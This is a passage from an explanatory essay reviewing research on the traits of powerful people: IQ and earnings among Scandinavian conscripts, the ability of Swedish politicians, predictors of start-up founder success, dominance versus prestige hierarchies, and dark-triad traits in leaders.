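However, the Swedish sample may be unusual. Keuschnigg and colleagues started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. They kept only Swedish-born men with a conscription score and a complete 11-year work record around age 40, which left fewer than one in ten. If these conditions excluded many of the ablest high earners, they would flatten the curve. Terviö's strictest Finnish sample also required 11 full years of earnings, but it covered 336,000 men, and dropping the requirement made little difference.

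The Swedish figures also cover only wages, while the Finnish ones add income from a man's own business. Owners can often choose whether to take their money as wages or profit, which would matter most among high earners, but Terviö got much the same Finnish curve without business income. The Finnish statistics office had replaced every wage in the top 1% with the median for that group, but if anything this should have hidden a rise at the top.

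Terviö also wondered whether some future high earners in Sweden had not tried very hard on the test, which Swedes took before military service and Finns took in their first weeks of service. But a good score could get a Swedish conscript a better posting, and men who did badly on purpose would have to be concentrated among later top earners to produce the plateau. Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income* suggests that the Swedish men were at an earlier stage in their careers than the Finns. This seems unlikely, because both studies looked at earnings between about ages 35 and 45. Terviö called the difference a mystery, and Keuschnigg and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

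The two sides disagree much more about the shape of the curve than about how intelligent top earners are. In all three countries, the top 1% of earners have an average IQ of roughly 115. Very few have low scores, at least in Finland and Norway, but many are only moderately above average. So neither study supports the idea that the best-paid people are generally the most intelligent.

The Swedish plateau also describes only how intelligent the people at each level of pay are, so intelligence above 115 could still help a man earn more, and a very able man's chance of reaching the top could still be far better than average. In Finland, average earnings rose with ability across the whole range. The top-scoring 1% of men had a wage in the national top 1% in only 11% of the years between ages 35 and 45. That is still much better than the average worker's 1%, though men of that age earn more than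 most. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* reviews two other analyses of Swedish conscripts, which found a fairly stable link between ability and earnings across the range.

### Elected politicians

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched Swedish registers to everyone who stood for a municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. They had conscription scores for the male politicians born between 1951 and 1980. They used a leadership score instead of the closely related general non-cognitive rating. The military gave leadership scores only to men who scored at least 5 on the intelligence test, roughly 60% of those tested. The table converts the cognitive scores to IQs and gives the leadership scores in SDs above the average of the men who had one. The last column covers the fathers of politicians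 of both sexes.

| Group | Average IQ | Leadership score | Father in the highest occupational class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful council candidates | 104 | 0.2 | 11% |
| Elected councillors | 107 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Mayors | 110 | 0.7 | 12% |
| Members of parliament | 113 | 0.9 | 24% |

Intelligence and leadership scores both rise with each level of office. Mayors had the same average scores as the chief executives of companies with 25 to 249 employees, who earned about 50% more. Doctors and academic economists were more intelligent than members of parliament, but the economists had much lower leadership scores. If members of parliament were the most powerful people in Sweden, their average IQ would imply a correlation of only about 0.2 between intelligence and power, which is again close to the figure for leaders in general.

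Most of the difference seems to arise after people enter politics. Those who stood for a council and lost were only a little above average in ability, while members of parliament, most of whom had started on a council, were well above it. Swedish parties rank their candidates on a list and fill their seats largely in that order. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the candidate at the top of the list was more able on average than those at any lower rank, particularly where elections were close. Party colleagues can watch one another argue and write proposals for years, so they may judge ability better than voters do. The Swedish figures are therefore weaker evidence about countries where voters choose between individual candidates.

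Shared family background explains less than a third of elected councillors' advantage over the population in cognitive ability and leadership scores. Dal Bó and colleagues compared councillors with their own siblings to test whether councillors score higher because they come from privileged families. The gap in cognitive ability between councillors and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the population, and for leadership scores it was 78%. The comparison does not show that parties notice intelligence itself, because the more intelligent of two brothers will usually also have better school results and a better job, which may impress a party.

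Dal Bó and colleagues call the system an "inclusive meritocracy" because politicians come from all kinds of families. This describes councillors and mayors, whose fathers had almost exactly average incomes for their generation, better than it describes members of parliament. The fathers of members of parliament were on average at the 60th percentile of income, and were more than twice as likely as other men to be in the highest occupational class. This bias towards well-off families is still weaker than among doctors and the chief executives of large companies. Councillors whose fathers were in the bottom quarter for income scored 0.50 SDs above other men from such families, while those whose fathers were in the top quarter scored 0.39 SDs above other men from similar families.

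### Women, other countries and wealth

The military tested only men, so these scores exclude the 42% of Swedish members of parliament who were women. As a rough substitute, Dal Bó and colleagues compared each person's earnings with those of people of the same sex and similar age, education and line of work. By that measure, female politicians stood out from other women at least as much as male politicians did from other men.

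Sweden, Norway and Finland are also rich countries with good state schools and fairly equal incomes. The top 1% receive about 9% of national income in Sweden and 20% in the United States, excluding capital gains. Adams and colleagues expect chief executives elsewhere to be similar, since Sweden has more large companies per head than the United States or Britain, and those companies probably choose their leaders as carefully. The findings on politicians are harder to generalise. A stable democracy with strong parties and publicly funded campaigns gives able people from ordinary families a better chance than most systems do, and the Swedish results are not evidence of who rises in a dictatorship.

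Earnings don't reliably show who has the largest fortunes, because those fortunes mostly come from owning companies that have risen in value. A founder who takes a small salary and owns shares worth a billion euros could appear in the Swedish wage data as a man with an average income.

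## What distinguishes the founders of highly successful companies?

The traits that successful founders share can't show what made them succeed, because founders who failed may have had the same traits. Books and articles about successful founders tend to list such traits, including boldness, persistence and having left university early. Treating them as the causes of success is an example of survivorship bias.

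Interviews with successful founders alone cannot show whether a trait helps people succeed, because failed founders may have it just as often or more often. Suppose that 1,000 people start companies, 100 succeed, and 80 of those 100 are bold. If 720 of the 900 failed founders are also bold, the success rate is 10% for both bold and cautious founders. If 810 of the failed founders are bold, the success rate is about 9% for the bold and 18% for the cautious. A journalist who interviewed only the successful founders would find that 80% were bold in either case, and might wrongly conclude that boldness helped them succeed.

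Comparing successful founders with ordinary employees doesn't solve the problem either, because any difference could reflect who starts a company or who succeeds at it. To separate the two, researchers need data that include founders who failed.

### Age and experience

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new American companies were 45.0 years old on average when they started. Many people think of great founders as much younger, like Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, who were both 19 when they founded their companies. The study used administrative records on firms, workers and owners, which cover companies whether or not they became famous. The results were similar for high-technology industries, for places with many start-ups, and for companies whose owners successfully sold them or listed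 them on the stock market.

The average age of highly successful founders shows that young founders like Gates and Zuckerberg are exceptions. It does not by itself show that being older helps, since founders of failed companies may be middle-aged too. Success rates are more informative, and they were much higher among founders who had already worked in the same industry. A 45-year-old has had time to gain that experience, along with savings and contacts, and any of these could be what helps.

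Founders can also get ideas and credibility from former employers. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) cites research by Amar Bhide, who found that many founders of companies in the Inc. 500, a list of fast-growing American firms, got the idea while working for someone else. Because Bhide studied only successful companies, his finding doesn't show whether founders who got their ideas this way were more likely to succeed. The paper also cites Aaron Chatterji, who compared new medical device companies with one another and found that those whose founders came from prominent firms tended to get higher valuations, and to get funding and product approval sooner.

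### Test scores, rule-breaking and family money

*Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) provides the best-known evidence on what future founders are like when young. It uses a survey that had followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were 15 to 22 years old. In 1980 they took an aptitude test used by the American armed forces. They also answered 20 questions about things like shoplifting, fighting, drug use and trouble with the police, which Levine and Rubinstein combined into an index of illicit activity.

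Most self-employed people are not founders in the usual sense, and many are carpenters or truck drivers who work alone. Levine and Rubinstein therefore counted only owners of incorporated businesses as entrepreneurs. Incorporation makes the business legally separate from its owner and limits what the owner can lose, which is most useful for large, risky investments. Most owners seem to incorporate at the start rather than after their business succeeds, since 85% of the people who ended a period of self-employment with an incorporated business had also begun it with one.

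As teenagers and young adults, the future owners of incorporated businesses scored higher on the aptitude test than future employees, had more self-esteem, and broke more rules. The average difference in rule-breaking was modest, at 0.2 SDs, but the future owners were twice as likely to say that they had taken something by force. Their rule-breaking probably did not just reflect a taste for risk. With other traits held constant, the rule-breaking index had little relation to how people answered a question about a financial gamble, although they answered it 26 years later, in 2006.

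Levine and Rubinstein emphasise the combination of high test scores and rule-breaking, but its effect on who becomes an owner is small. They compare an average person with someone at the 75th percentile on the test and a quarter of a standard deviation above average in rule-breaking. Beyond the separate effects of each trait, the combination raises the second person's odds of owning an incorporated business rather than being an employee by 6.6%. The higher test score alone would raise the odds by about 17% in another of their models. The combination also seems to matter for success. People with both traits gained more income than others when they became owners of incorporated businesses, but earned less than others if they ran unincorporated ones.

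An extra $100,000 a year in parental income, enough to move a family from the 10th to the 90th percentile, was also associated with more than 55% higher odds of owning an incorporated business, even after controlling for the person's own traits and the parents' education. That would raise a 4% chance to about 6%. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the aptitude test was associated with a similar increase in the odds, roughly 64%. Women had half the odds of men.

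It is less clear that the money itself makes the difference. Levine and Rubinstein suggest that people from poorer families have trouble raising capital. Consistent with this, family income did not predict who ran an unincorporated business, which usually needs less money. But rich parents also provide contacts, advice and somewhere to live if the business fails. A lottery win would be a better test because it gives people money without changing their upbringing. An inheritance is a weaker test than a lottery win because, although its timing is partly chance, people who inherit a lot mostly grew up in richer families.

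These results are about people who start fairly ordinary businesses. The median incorporated business had two employees in its owner's first year of running it full-time. But the owners had usually done well in their earlier jobs. Among white men working full-time, future owners had earned about $28,000 a year more as employees than others with the same education, experience and measured traits.

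### Personality

Few founders of large companies will take a personality test for researchers, so two large studies inferred their personalities from their tweets. In *Founder personality and entrepreneurial outcomes*, Freiberg and Matz (2023) trained a statistical model to predict the personality test results of 65,598 Facebook users from their posts, then applied it to the tweets of technology founders. They linked the results to Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, for 10,541 founder-company pairs. They used only tweets from the two years before each company began, so the company's success or failure could not have affected them.

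Neuroticism was a disadvantage at every stage. More neurotic founders raised about $90,000 less in their first round of funding and were 16% less likely to have an exit, according to Columbia Business School, where Freiberg and Matz work. If one company in five has an exit, that would lower the chance from 20% to about 17%. Founders who were more open or more agreeable were 5% more likely to raise a first round, but neither trait made a difference afterwards. Extraversion had no significant effect, although it is the trait that best predicts who becomes a leader in general.

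Conscientious founders raised about $170,000 more, but were 15% less likely to have an exit. Freiberg and Matz suggest that careful, organised people impress investors but adapt too slowly in a fast-moving industry. Another possible explanation is that conscientious founders may prefer to keep running a sound company rather than sell it, which would count as a failure in this analysis.

*The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) studied 25,214 founders of 21,187 companies, also from Crunchbase. A company counted as successful if it was bought, bought another company or went public, and 3,442 (16%) did. A commercial program, IBM Watson Personality Insights, estimated each founder's traits from at least 150 words of tweets. Each company was represented by its highest-scoring founder on each trait, and these founders tended to score higher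 on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness in successful companies than in the others.

In the study, personality alone distinguished entrepreneurs from employees with 82.5% accuracy. But this result compares entrepreneurs with employees, not with failed founders. The employees also came from the 112 occupations least common among people who start companies. A program that analyzes tweets might distinguish the two groups simply because founders and cashiers write about different things.

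McCarthy and colleagues also found that companies with three or more founders were over twice as likely to succeed as those with one. They think this is partly because a team can combine useful personalities, such as an adventurous founder and a trustworthy one. But the difference could also arise because promising ideas attract co-founders and larger teams have more contacts. The researchers sorted founders into six personality types and found three trios of types that did especially well. Six types can form 56 trios if types can repeat, so a few would probably look good by chance.

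The two studies disagree about extraversion and conscientiousness, and on these traits Freiberg and Matz seem more reliable because the tweets they analyzed came before the outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues included companies founded as early as 1990, long before Twitter existed, and they acknowledge that failure can change how a founder writes. Both studies also rely on a directory that under-represents failed companies. The effects are modest in any case. *Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* reports that the Big Five explain about 10 to 15% of the variation in entrepreneurial performance.

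### Do successful founders succeed again?

If founders succeed because of something about themselves, those who have succeeded once should do better than others the next time. Gompers and colleagues tested this on 8,753 founders of American companies that had raised venture capital from investors who specialise in young, risky companies. The founders had joined the companies between 1986 and 2000, and success meant the company had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. Other things equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding, compared with 22% for those who had failed before and 21% for first-time founders.

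An advantage of only eight or nine percentage points is compatible with large differences between founders, because one success or failure is a poor measure of a founder's chances. Suppose half of all founders have a 12% chance of success with every company they start, and the other half have a 36% chance, which is three times as high but still means they fail most of the time. Three quarters of those who succeed the first time will belong to the stronger half, so the group's average chance the next time will be 30%. Those who fail the first time will have an average chance of 22%. Gompers and colleagues found these same success rates for founders with a previous company.

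The figure for failed founders probably overstates how well they do in general, because it covers only those whom investors were willing to back again, and most are never backed again. Of the founders who started a second company with venture capital, 36.7% had succeeded with their first, while 25.3% of all first companies succeeded.

A sense of timing seems to be part of what founders carry from one company to the next. Of the computer companies started in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those started in 1985. Founders who had chosen a good industry and year the first time were more likely to do so again. Gompers and colleagues found no sign that this was because success had made them richer, and they conclude that timing is a skill and not just luck.

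But reputation also helps. Founders who had shown good timing beat other companies in the same industry and year with their next venture, but founders who had beaten their competitors the first time did not show better timing later. Gompers and colleagues infer that a good record attracts better engineers, customers and suppliers, which makes the next company more likely to succeed. First-time founders and those who had failed were more likely to succeed with backing from a leading venture capital firm, but founders who had already succeeded were not. This may be because proven founders no longer need an investor's good name, but it could also be because leading firms are better at spotting unknown talent.

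Studies of more ordinary businesses also find that experienced founders do better. Kathryn Shaw and Anders Sørensen compared about 215,000 Danish firms between 2001 and 2013, and founders who had started more than one firm outperformed novices by a wide margin, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Lafontaine and Shaw's *Serial Entrepreneurship* (2016) found that retail businesses in Texas lasted longer if the owner had run a business before.

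Founders who start a second company may do better because they learned from the first, or because they were more able to begin with. *Selection and Serial Entrepreneurs* used the same American survey as Levine and Rubinstein to separate these explanations, and found that differences in ability mattered more. Learning made a visible difference only when the new company was in a closely related line of business. This fits Azoulay and colleagues' finding that experience in the same industry is the kind that helps.

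### The most successful companies

Recent research on very large successes uses a stricter standard. In VCBench, a dataset for testing how well AI models predict which founders will succeed, a founder counts as successful if the company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that amount. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company started with $100,000 to $4 million and did not sell, go public or raise substantial further funding within eight years (*Rule Forest*, 2025).

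In a public set of 4,500 of these founders, 9% were successes. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) reports a success rate of 8.5% for founders who had never sold a company or taken one public, 22.8% for those who had done so once, and 60% for those who had done so twice. The 60% figure is probably based on very few people, but founders with even one earlier exit succeeded about 2.7 times as often as those with none. In the data of Gompers and colleagues, an earlier success raised the chance of another by less than half.

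Some of this difference is probably real, because a moderate advantage raises the chance of an extreme result proportionally more than the chance of an ordinary one. In *The Impact of Firm Performance on Macroeconomic Outcomes*, De Vera, Félix and colleagues (2024) similarly found that people who own several firms are three times as likely to own a fast-growing one, though this may be partly because they have more firms. The VCBench definitions also exaggerate the effect of a good record, because they leave out middling results, such as a sale for $100 million, and count money raised as success. A founder who raised $600 million for an AI company on the strength of a previous exit would count as a success even if the new company had not yet sold anything.

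Attending a prestigious university did not help to predict success in this dataset, and *When Career Data Runs Out* calls it "noise" on its own. Elite education may still help founders, but mostly before they raise money, by providing co-founders and introductions to investors. The data would not show that benefit because everyone in it had already raised money, which is another case of range restriction.

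Facts about the company, as well as founders' traits, can help predict whether a start-up will succeed. *What Matters Most?* (2025), a meta-analysis of AI systems that make such predictions, found that the best predictors were company characteristics such as location, along with investors, funding history and online following. But investors and followers often arrive because a company is already doing well, so predictions that use them provide little evidence about whether the founder or the circumstances produced that early success.

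## Do ruthless people rise, or respected ones?

In Levine and Rubinstein's study, future business owners were twice as likely as future employees to have taken something by force when they were young, which fits a common belief that ruthless people get ahead. Psychologists used to disagree about whether they do. Some argued that groups give influence to members who seem competent and generous, and that bullying doesn't gain people influence. Others thought that human hierarchies, like those of other animals, rest partly on threats and attacks.

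Both ruthless and respected people may rise. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that people gain rank through dominance or prestige. Dominance is rank gained by force, threat or intimidation. Prestige is rank that people freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value.

Dominance is common among animals and probably evolved to limit fights over scarce resources (Zhu et al., 2026, *From Reading to Following*). A weaker animal that gives way loses some food or a mate but avoids injury. Among people, the threat is more often the loss of a job or income.

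Henrich and Gil-White argue that prestige arises because people learn much of what they know by copying others. A skilled hunter is easier to copy from close by, so learners compete for the hunter's company and offer flattery, favours and deference in return. The hunter gains influence without threatening anyone. According to *By Reverence, Not Fear*, there is almost no evidence of prestige in other species, probably because they depend much less on learning from one another.

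*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with two businessmen. Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company for decades, humiliated his employees and told those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." Warren Buffett is known for trusting his executives, and other business leaders travel to Nebraska to ask his advice. Ford is a better example of how dominance works than of how people rise by it. He was the founder's grandson, and his temper frightened people because he could fire them. A junior clerk with the same temper would probably have lost his job.

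### Strangers around a table

Cheng and colleagues tested whether being feared and being respected can both bring influence in the same group. They put 191 Canadian students who did not know one another into 36 single-sex groups of four to six. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and a good score would earn each member $5. Afterwards, the students rated one another on dominance, with statements such as "I am afraid of him/her", and on prestige, with statements such as "I respect and admire him/her".

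The table shows how strongly each set of ratings correlated with three measures of influence and with being liked.

| Outcome | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking by group members | -0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige both brought influence in almost every group, and the two were unrelated. Students were neither more nor less likely to respect a groupmate they found intimidating, and they liked only those they respected.

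In a follow-up, 59 other students wore eye trackers while they watched two minutes of video showing three members of one group. Viewers looked at a person about two seconds longer for each extra point of dominance or prestige on a scale from 1 to 7, even after allowing for how much the person talked and where they sat.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that groups ignore pushy people, but the correlations with rated influence probably overstate the effect, because members who saw someone get their way may have decided afterwards that the person was dominant. On the third measure, which avoids this problem, each trait accounts for only about 3% of the variation. That measure is also imperfect, since a student whose private ranking happened to be typical would seem influential even if they said nothing. The students weren't very frightened, either. The average dominance score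 was 2.3 out of 7, and a student one SD above the average scored only 3.2, so "dominance" here probably meant talking over people more than making them afraid.

Respect also may not go to the people who know most. *Two Ways to the Top* treats prestige as a reward for expertise, but *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found that neither prestige nor dominance was related to how much members knew about the task. Perhaps members earned respect for something else, or for seeming knowledgeable.

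### Small societies, chimpanzees and bullies

Both routes also exist in societies without companies or governments. Some of the best evidence comes from the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. In *Why do men seek status?*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2011) compared men who had influence in the community with men who were likely to win a fight. Both groups got support from allies and deference from rivals, and had more children within marriage than other men their age. The children of influential men were also less likely to die young. Earlier research on Amazonian villagers, summarised by Cheng and colleagues, found that respected men tended to be generous, to be good hunters and food producers, and to have many allies.

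Prestige can build on itself. Anthropologists have described Melanesian "Big Men" who attract followers through skill and wealth, organise them to produce more, and share the surplus, which attracts more followers. *By Reverence, Not Fear* notes that such a leader may later exploit his followers, so a man can rise by prestige and then use his position to dominate.

Chimpanzees have dominance but little or no prestige, yet the strongest male often does not lead. In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) and later writing, the primatologist Frans de Waal described three males in a Dutch zoo. Luit took the top rank from an older male, Yeroen. Yeroen then helped a younger male, Nikkie, become leader, and got more chances to mate than his strength alone would have won him. When Nikkie and Yeroen fell out in 1980, Luit took the top rank again. Within months, the other two attacked him together one night,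 and he died of his wounds.

Zoo animals cannot leave, which may make their conflicts worse, but allies matter in the wild too. *Fitness benefits of coalitionary aggression in male chimpanzees* (Gilby and colleagues, 2013) used 14 years of records from Gombe National Park in Tanzania and found that males who joined others in attacks were more likely to rise in rank, especially if their partners did not form alliances with one another. Such a male is hard to replace, and his partners are less likely to unite against him. Males at Gombe have also led in different ways. Foster and colleagues (2009) compared three who had held the top rank and found that Frodo, who was very large, seldom groomed other males, while the much smaller Wilkie groomed them often, apparently to keep their support.

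The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that human groups took this further. In his account, people in hunter-gatherer bands are as inclined to dominate as chimpanzees are, but the rest of the band unites to stop anyone who tries. They start by mocking a bully or ignoring his orders. If he persists, they may move away from him, expel him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the many dominate the few. Weapons make a strong man easier to kill, and language lets the others agree on a plan while he is absent.

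Boehm collected reports of such behaviour from dozens of societies. These reports are strong evidence that people can bring down bullies, but weaker evidence of how often they do. Anthropologists tend to hear and write about the dramatic cases, and a bully who went unpunished for years may not have produced a story.

Bringing down bullies would not make a group equal. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* reports an experiment that measured how strongly people favour those whom others already follow. When the researchers put the result into a simulation of group decisions, a few individuals ended up leading, although nobody in the model could coerce anyone. They see this as a challenge to the view that prehistoric societies were egalitarian, but the two ideas are compatible, because a band may refuse to take orders from anyone and still nearly always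 do what its best hunter suggests.

### The dark triad

Fear and respect describe how others respond to a person. Psychologists who measure ruthlessness as a personal trait usually study the dark triad, a term coined in 2002 for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. All three vary across the population, and high scorers in these studies rarely have a clinical disorder.

Narcissists feel superior and entitled to special treatment. In the usual narcissism questionnaire, people choose one statement from each pair, such as "I like to be the center of attention" or "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". Machiavellians distrust others, want control and status, and are willing to manipulate people to get them. Psychopathy combines boldness, impulsiveness and meanness. People who score high on these traits tend to feel less for others (affective empathy), but the relationship is modest. *Cold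 hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis, puts the correlation with affective empathy at about -0.13 for narcissism, -0.29 for Machiavellianism and -0.35 for psychopathy.

According to *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, all three traits combine an assertive, outgoing part that resembles extraversion with a hostile part that amounts to low agreeableness. The assertive part might help a career, while the hostile part might harm it. A study that finds dark traits among leaders may therefore show only that leaders are assertive and outgoing.

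Narcissists seem to become leaders because they are extraverted, with no help from their arrogance or sense of entitlement. *Narcissism and leadership*, by Grijalva and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emerging as a leader, across 18 samples and 3,131 people. Narcissism also correlates at 0.55 with extraversion, which correlates at 0.33 with emerging as a leader. If narcissists became leaders only because they are extraverted, the expected correlation would be about 0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18, slightly more than the actual figure.

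Narcissists' advantage in emerging as leaders also appears to fade with time. The correlation between narcissism and emergence was 0.18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them for longer, although the difference could be chance. In one experiment that Grijalva and colleagues describe, Delroy Paulhus had groups of students meet over several weeks. After the first meeting, students rated the narcissists in their group as confident and entertaining, but by the end they rated them as hostile, arrogant and cold. Most of the research on emergence used student discussions like these, so it may exaggerate how well narcissists do in organisations where people work together for years.

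Narcissism has almost no relation to leading well, with a correlation of 0.03. More narcissistic people do rate their own leadership more highly (a correlation of 0.29), but their supervisors' ratings are barely related to narcissism (0.04). Grijalva and colleagues also found signs that moderately narcissistic leaders do best, so the overall correlation could be near zero because some self-confidence helps and too much hurts.

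Followers of narcissists may still suffer. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), which pools 24 samples, reports a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership. If narcissistic leaders are nevertheless at least as effective as others, it is probably because their drive makes up for some of the harm or because their own bosses see little of it.

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled 92 studies of psychopathy. People with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but the link was weak. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" for claims that executive suites are full of psychopaths. According to a summary by Landay and Harms, leaders with psychopathic tendencies were slightly less effective, and their employees strongly disliked them. Men with these tendencies were more likely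 to become leaders, while women with them got worse ratings for how they led.

A weak correlation can still matter at the top. If psychopathic traits and power correlate at 0.1 and both follow a normal distribution, about 2% of people at the one-in-a-thousand level of power would be in the top 1% for psychopathic traits. That is twice the share in the general population, but far below the one in five chief executives claimed in some headlines.

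*Corporate psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) found a somewhat higher rate of psychopathy among managers. Of 203 people whom companies had chosen for management training, about 4% scored above the usual clinical threshold. That is only eight people, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large. Managers with more psychopathic traits got better marks for charisma and presentation but worse marks for performance, which suggests that they impressed the people who promoted them without doing the job well.

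The most surprising finding is that Machiavellians, who scheme for power, were neither more nor less likely than other people to hold leadership roles or to seem effective to their bosses and coworkers (Dolan, 2025, *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*). It comes from Marbut, Harms and Credé, who combined 163 samples with more than half a million participants. The followers of Machiavellian leaders fared much worse, with more abuse and burnout. Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half of the variation in how good followers thought their relationship with their leader was. This is probably too high, because followers who dislike a boss will tend to call the boss manipulative as well.

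Scheming may help only people who are good at it. *Machiavellian Leader Effectiveness* studied 153 leaders together with their superiors and subordinates. Machiavellian leaders with strong political skill (the ability to read and influence people at work) inspired their staff and led effectively, while those without it did badly. If the benefits to skilled schemers are about as large as the harm to unskilled ones, the average effect of scheming will be close to zero.

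Dark traits do not seem to make people better at their jobs in general. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) found that Machiavellians and psychopaths performed slightly worse across 245 samples. So when these traits help a career, they probably do so by making a good impression. Durham University's *Professor Susanne Braun explores the dark side of leadership* (2026), which introduces a collection of new research, similarly suggests that they help people appear confident, decisive and ambitious.

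### Chief executives and presidents

Chief executives seldom agree to take personality tests, so researchers have looked for signs of narcissism in public records. *It's All about Me* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2007) assessed 111 chief executives of computer companies using measures such as the size of their photograph in the annual report and how much more they earned than the next best-paid person in the company. The more narcissistic ones made more and larger acquisitions, and their companies' results swung between extremes, but on average were no better or worse than those of other companies.

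This creates the same survivorship bias as with founders. If narcissists take bigger gambles, they will be over-represented among both the most celebrated chief executives and the greatest failures, even though narcissism made no difference to the average result.

The evidence on presidents comes from personality questionnaires that experts filled in about them. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld et al., 2012) covered 42 presidents, up to George W. Bush, and found that historians gave those with more of the bold, calm traits of psychopathy higher ratings for overall performance, persuasiveness and crisis management. The impulsive, antisocial traits had no such benefit and were associated with impeachment attempts and tolerance of unethical behaviour in the administration. Watts and colleagues (2013) found that grandiose narcissism in presidents was associated with both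 higher ratings of greatness and more unethical conduct.

These findings, like the estimates of presidents' IQs, are less reliable because the experts knew how each presidency turned out. They are also mostly about performance in office. But Watts and colleagues found that presidents were more narcissistic than the general population, which suggests that narcissism helps people reach the presidency, or at least makes them want it.

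### Disagreeable people's careers

Most of this research measures personality in people who already lead, or measures personality and leadership at the same time. It therefore cannot show whether unpleasant people rise or power makes people unpleasant.

*People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) separated the two explanations by measuring personality before careers began. Students at American universities had taken a Big Five test in a course, most as undergraduates and others while studying for a business degree. About 14 years later, 457 of them reported their influence at work, their control over subordinates, and their rank in the hierarchy. A second study of 214 other former students also surveyed 540 of their coworkers.

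Students who had been selfish, quarrelsome and manipulative had gained about as much power as the others. The standardised effect of disagreeableness was 0.05 in the first study and 0.02 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Extraversion had an effect of about 0.25 in both, so the method could detect a trait that mattered. Earlier research also found that, on average, agreeableness barely predicts who becomes a leader. College grades did not predict power either among the 317 people whose grades Anderson and colleagues had, but students who had all got into the same university would not have varied much in ability.

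The second study suggests why disagreeable people did neither better nor worse. Participants and their coworkers described how the participants behaved at work, and four kinds of behaviour correlated with having more power: building alliances and using influence (0.49), competence (0.45), generosity and concern for others (0.36), and aggression and intimidation (0.21). Disagreeable people were more aggressive but less generous, and in the researchers' model the effects of these two differences on power nearly cancelled out. Each SD of disagreeableness raised power by about 0.11 SDs through aggression and lowered it by about 0.16 SDs through lack of generosity.

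Extraverts did more of all four behaviours. Building alliances, which matters most, also decided who led the chimpanzees in the Dutch zoo.

The explanation is less certain than the main result. Anderson and colleagues measured behaviour and power at the same time, so some people may have become intimidating because they already had power. Participants also supplied their coworkers' addresses, and a bully would probably not have chosen a victim. This could hide some of the damage bullying does to relationships.

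Aggression was the least useful of the four kinds of behaviour, yet dominance worked about as well as prestige in Cheng and colleagues' groups. The difference is most likely due to how long people had to deal with each other. Students who will never meet again have little to gain from standing up to a pushy member for 20 minutes, but colleagues can spend years withholding help, warning others and backing a rival.

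The sample limits what we can conclude about great power. The participants were about 38 on average, younger than most people are when they reach the top of an organisation. In the first study, Anderson and colleagues also left out anyone working in an organisation with fewer than five people, which excludes many founders. That study also can't rule out a correlation between disagreeableness and power as large as 0.14. If that were the true correlation, people at the one-in-a-thousand level of power would on average be 0.43 SDs more disagreeable than the population, or more disagreeable than about two thirds of people. That difference would be noticeable, but too small to suggest that most powerful people are ruthless.

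Anderson and colleagues think that power itself makes people more disagreeable, because powerful people can get away with being rude. People may then believe that disagreeable people rise faster, even if they do not, because they meet a rude boss and assume that rudeness got him there. But disagreeable people did not rise more slowly either, so these organisations failed to keep selfish and deceitful people away from power.

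Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not directly apply to elections, but that disagreeable politicians might find it harder to keep the allies they need. Research on the US Senate supports this. *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (ten Brinke et al., 2016) coded the expressions, gestures and voices of 151 senators in recorded speeches for signs of the dark triad and of virtues such as courage and wisdom. It measured influence by how many colleagues co-sponsored a senator's bills. Senators who showed signs of virtue became more influential after taking a leadership role, while those who showed signs of psychopathy gained no influence or lost some.

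Judging character from how someone moves and speaks is risky, because a skilled politician can act courageous. Co-sponsorship also measures power that depends on goodwill, so a senator who gets his way by threatening to block other people's bills would not score well. All 151 senators had already won a seat, so the study is better evidence about using power than about getting it.

### When ruthlessness pays

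Anderson and colleagues found little sign that ruthless people do better in workplaces where everyone is aggressive, a pattern that a near-zero average could have hidden. In their first study, disagreeable people did slightly better in combative organisations than elsewhere, but the difference could be due to chance, and in the second there was hardly any difference. Disagreeable people also did no better if they changed jobs often, which might have let them leave a bad reputation behind.

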